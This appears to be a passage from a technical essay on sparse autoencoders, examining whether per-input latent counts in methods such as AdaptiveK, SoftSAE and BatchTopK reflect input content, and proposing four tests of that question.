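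Yao and colleagues also show that $k$ rises almost linearly with complexity, but this follows from the formula and doesn't show whether complex texts need more latents. Their results from varying the formula's steepness, which is 6 by default, are more useful. A steeper curve gives simple texts fewer latents and complex texts more.

| Steepness | Range of sizes | Average size | Variance explained |
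|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

The range of sizes triples from the first row to the last, but the variance explained rises by only 0.004. Even that may come from the higher average size. When Yao and colleagues raised the upper limit on size instead, the average went from 214 to 313 latents and the variance explained rose by 0.025. At that rate, the 44-latent increase in average size between the first and last rows should have added about 0.01 by itself. Widening the range therefore seems to have gained nothing and may have done slight harm.

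The differences are small enough to be noise, and the paper reports variance explained of 0.743 in one table and 0.80 in another for what appears to be the same default setting. Still, if complexity scores predicted well where latents reduce error, giving the scores more influence should have helped.

### Learning the size from reconstruction

SoftSAE uses a small network, rather than complexity scores, to predict each input's explanation size from its activation, up to twice the target average. The training loss penalises an average size above the target. It also slightly penalises an average just below the target, because SAEs trained without that margin tended to exceed the target in use. For most of training, a smooth version of TopK gives latents partial weights so that the size can change gradually. The final phase freezes the predictor and switches to ordinary TopK.

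This design does not tie explanation size to human ideas of complexity, so a link between them is a real finding. Stępień and colleagues found that the images with the smallest explanations mostly showed one object on a plain background, while those with the largest mostly contained text or several objects.

They also removed some of the content from images with large predicted sizes. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered the predicted size, while blurring or filling in the background lowered it more, perhaps because the rectangles added sharp edges. Comparing two versions of one image gives better evidence than comparing different images. But an image chosen for its unusually large predicted size is likely to get a smaller prediction after almost any change. Applying the same edits to images with average predicted sizes, and adding content as well as removing it, would rule out this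 explanation.

Sizes that follow visible complexity didn't improve reconstruction. On CLIP, SoftSAE did about as well as TopK and slightly worse than BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 302 latents for both, SoftSAE left 8.0 per cent of the variance unexplained and BatchTopK 7.2 per cent. The methods also differ in how they train, so the sizes may not explain the gap. But the result fits the distinction between the two kinds of need, because BatchTopK, whose sizes Stępień and colleagues call incidental, had the lower squared error.

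### Position in the text

Later tokens have more context behind them, so one might expect them to need longer explanations. *Priors in Time* argues that standard SAEs assume the opposite. The argument treats the training loss as a negative log-probability. The reconstruction error measures how probable the activations are given the latents, and the limit on size acts as a prior, an assumption about the latents before seeing any data. For BatchTopK, with a whole text of $T$ tokens as the batch, the limit is

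$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(k(x_t) - K\big) = 0$$

where $K$ is the target average. A Lagrange multiplier turns this limit into a penalty that is a sum with one term per token. The prior is the exponential of minus that sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$P\big(k(x_1),\dots,k(x_T)\big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\big(k(x_t)\big)$$

A product of identical terms means that sizes are independent between tokens and have the same distribution at every position.

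A trained SAE may not behave as its loss assumes. BatchTopK chooses latents from each token's activation, and neighbouring activations resemble each other, so neighbouring tokens can still have explanations of similar size. The fixed total has little effect on this. An extra latent for one token means one fewer for another, but in a batch of 4,096 tokens this produces a correlation of only about −1/4,095 between the sizes of any two explanations. BatchTopK can take context into account only through the token's own activation.

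Real text doesn't match the assumption. *Priors in Time* reports that in samples from The Pile, the intrinsic dimension of activations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) rises steadily with position in the text. It stays nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics don't change over time. Up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance is predictable from the previous 500 tokens.

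The rise in dimension suggests that later tokens need more latents but doesn't prove it. *Priors in Time* estimates dimension at each position across many texts, and a thousand texts on a thousand topics vary in many ways even though each may need only one latent for its topic. The paper does prove that where an activation can vary locally in $m$ directions, an SAE with fewer than $m$ latents must either reconstruct badly or use different latents for nearly identical activations.

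AdaptiveK gives a rough idea of how explanation size changes with token position. On Gemma-2-9B, its average size rose from 267 at the tenth token to 282 at the hundredth, then only to 290 at the thousandth. These sizes come from a probe trained to score whole texts, so they are weak evidence about individual tokens. A more direct test would be to plot the average $k(x)$ of a BatchTopK SAE against position, excluding the start marker.

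If later tokens get more latents, some of those latents may repeat information from earlier tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used the latents active on earlier tokens to correct the reconstruction of later ones. This removed part of the remaining error when the earlier latents came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled documents. *Priors in Time* therefore proposes predicting part of each activation from context and using sparse latents only for what is new. On web text, its error was 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's. Under this method, a token needs a long explanation when it adds a lot to its context, even if it also shares a lot with earlier tokens.

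### Latents that are active on many inputs

A larger $k(x)$ may also come from latents that have little to do with an input's specific content. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To test whether training creates them by accident, the researchers removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect, so dense latents seem to reflect something in the language model itself.

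At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of next words that begin with a particular letter. They make up 20 per cent of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. Each dense latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so all the dense latents together add at least 10.5 to the average L0. That would be over a fifth of the budget in an SAE with an average L0 of 50. This layer is an extreme case, because the number of dense latents rises just before the model's output.

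Some dense latents add a nearly constant amount to explanation size. They often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and it takes two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If exactly one of the pair is active on every token, the pair always adds one to $k(x)$ and doesn't make it vary. Other dense latents make size vary. Some tend to be active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not on words such as "the", and others depend on the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. These latents describe real properties of the input, but a token that activates them isn't necessarily harder to explain.

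Researchers could measure their share by splitting each size into dense and rare latents:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k) = \mathrm{Var}(k_{\text{dense}}) + \mathrm{Var}(k_{\text{rare}}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(k_{\text{dense}}, k_{\text{rare}})$$

If most of the variance comes from the dense part, the histogram is a poor measure of how many specific concepts each token contains. Dense latents may still be useful. One pair at layer 25 helps regulate how certain the model is about the next word, although fewer than half of all dense latents have an explanation so far.

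### Four tests

The simplest test groups inputs by type, such as start markers, function words, names and code, and reports the average explanation size and error for each group. Some of these results already exist, including the start-marker peak and AdaptiveK's results by position. This test alone can't show whether the extra budget goes to the inputs that need it, because hard inputs may have both more latents and more error even if every extra latent helps.

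A paired test avoids this problem by comparing two errors on the same input with the same dictionary:

$$\Delta(x) = E_x(\bar k) - E_x(k(x))$$

Here $\bar k$ is the average size. In the earlier example with eight latents and two inputs, giving the easy input three latents and the hard one five, instead of four each, yields −0.5 on the easy input and +2 on the hard one. A positive average means the uneven split lowers total error. The published work with masked images is similar, but it compares two versions of an input instead of two budgets. The test proposed here applies the swap test's fixed and free rules to each input separately.

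The third test measures how much error the last latent removes on each input, $E_x(k(x)-1) - E_x(k(x))$. If the method divides the budget well among inputs, this gain should be about the same on inputs with many latents as on inputs with few. If it is much lower on inputs with many, some of their latents are redundant, as Stępień and colleagues suspect. The derivation behind JumpReLU already uses the average gain from borderline latents. We propose comparing that gain between easy and hard inputs.

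The fourth test, also proposed here, shuffles the budgets. Researchers record $k(x)$ for every input, reassign these sizes among the inputs at random, and keep that many of each input's largest values. This leaves the histogram of sizes unchanged but removes the link between size and input. In the two-input example, the error is 3 with the right assignment and 8.25 with the sizes swapped, so random assignment averages about 5.6. That is worse than the 4.5 from an even split, because uneven sizes only help when they go to the right inputs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses shuffled documents in a similar way, but to break the link to context.

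Restricted shuffles of $k(x)$ can show where its useful information comes from. Researchers could shuffle the values among all tokens except start markers, or only among activations of similar length.

| Test | Favours content | Favours a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size and error by type | Sizes differ between types after excluding start markers and matching length | Differences disappear |
| Paired errors | Large gains on inputs with many latents, small losses on the rest | Losses cancel the gains |
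| Gain from the last latent | Similar on easy and hard inputs | Near zero or negative where $k(x)$ is large |
| Budgets shuffled among activations of similar length | Error rises clearly | Error hardly changes |

Suppose the error is 0.170 with the original sizes, 0.210 after shuffling them across all activations, and 0.172 after shuffling them only among activations of similar length. The original sizes would then be useful, but almost entirely because they follow length. If the restricted shuffle gave 0.205 instead, length would explain little of the benefit.

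Changing an input's budget can also raise the error just because the SAE didn't train at that size, as Gao and colleagues found for TopK. Researchers can reduce this problem by solving for the best values of the chosen latents, as Gao and colleagues did in another experiment, so that an extra latent never makes the reconstruction worse. Apart from that step, the shuffled-budget test needs only a trained SAE and the sizes it already produces.
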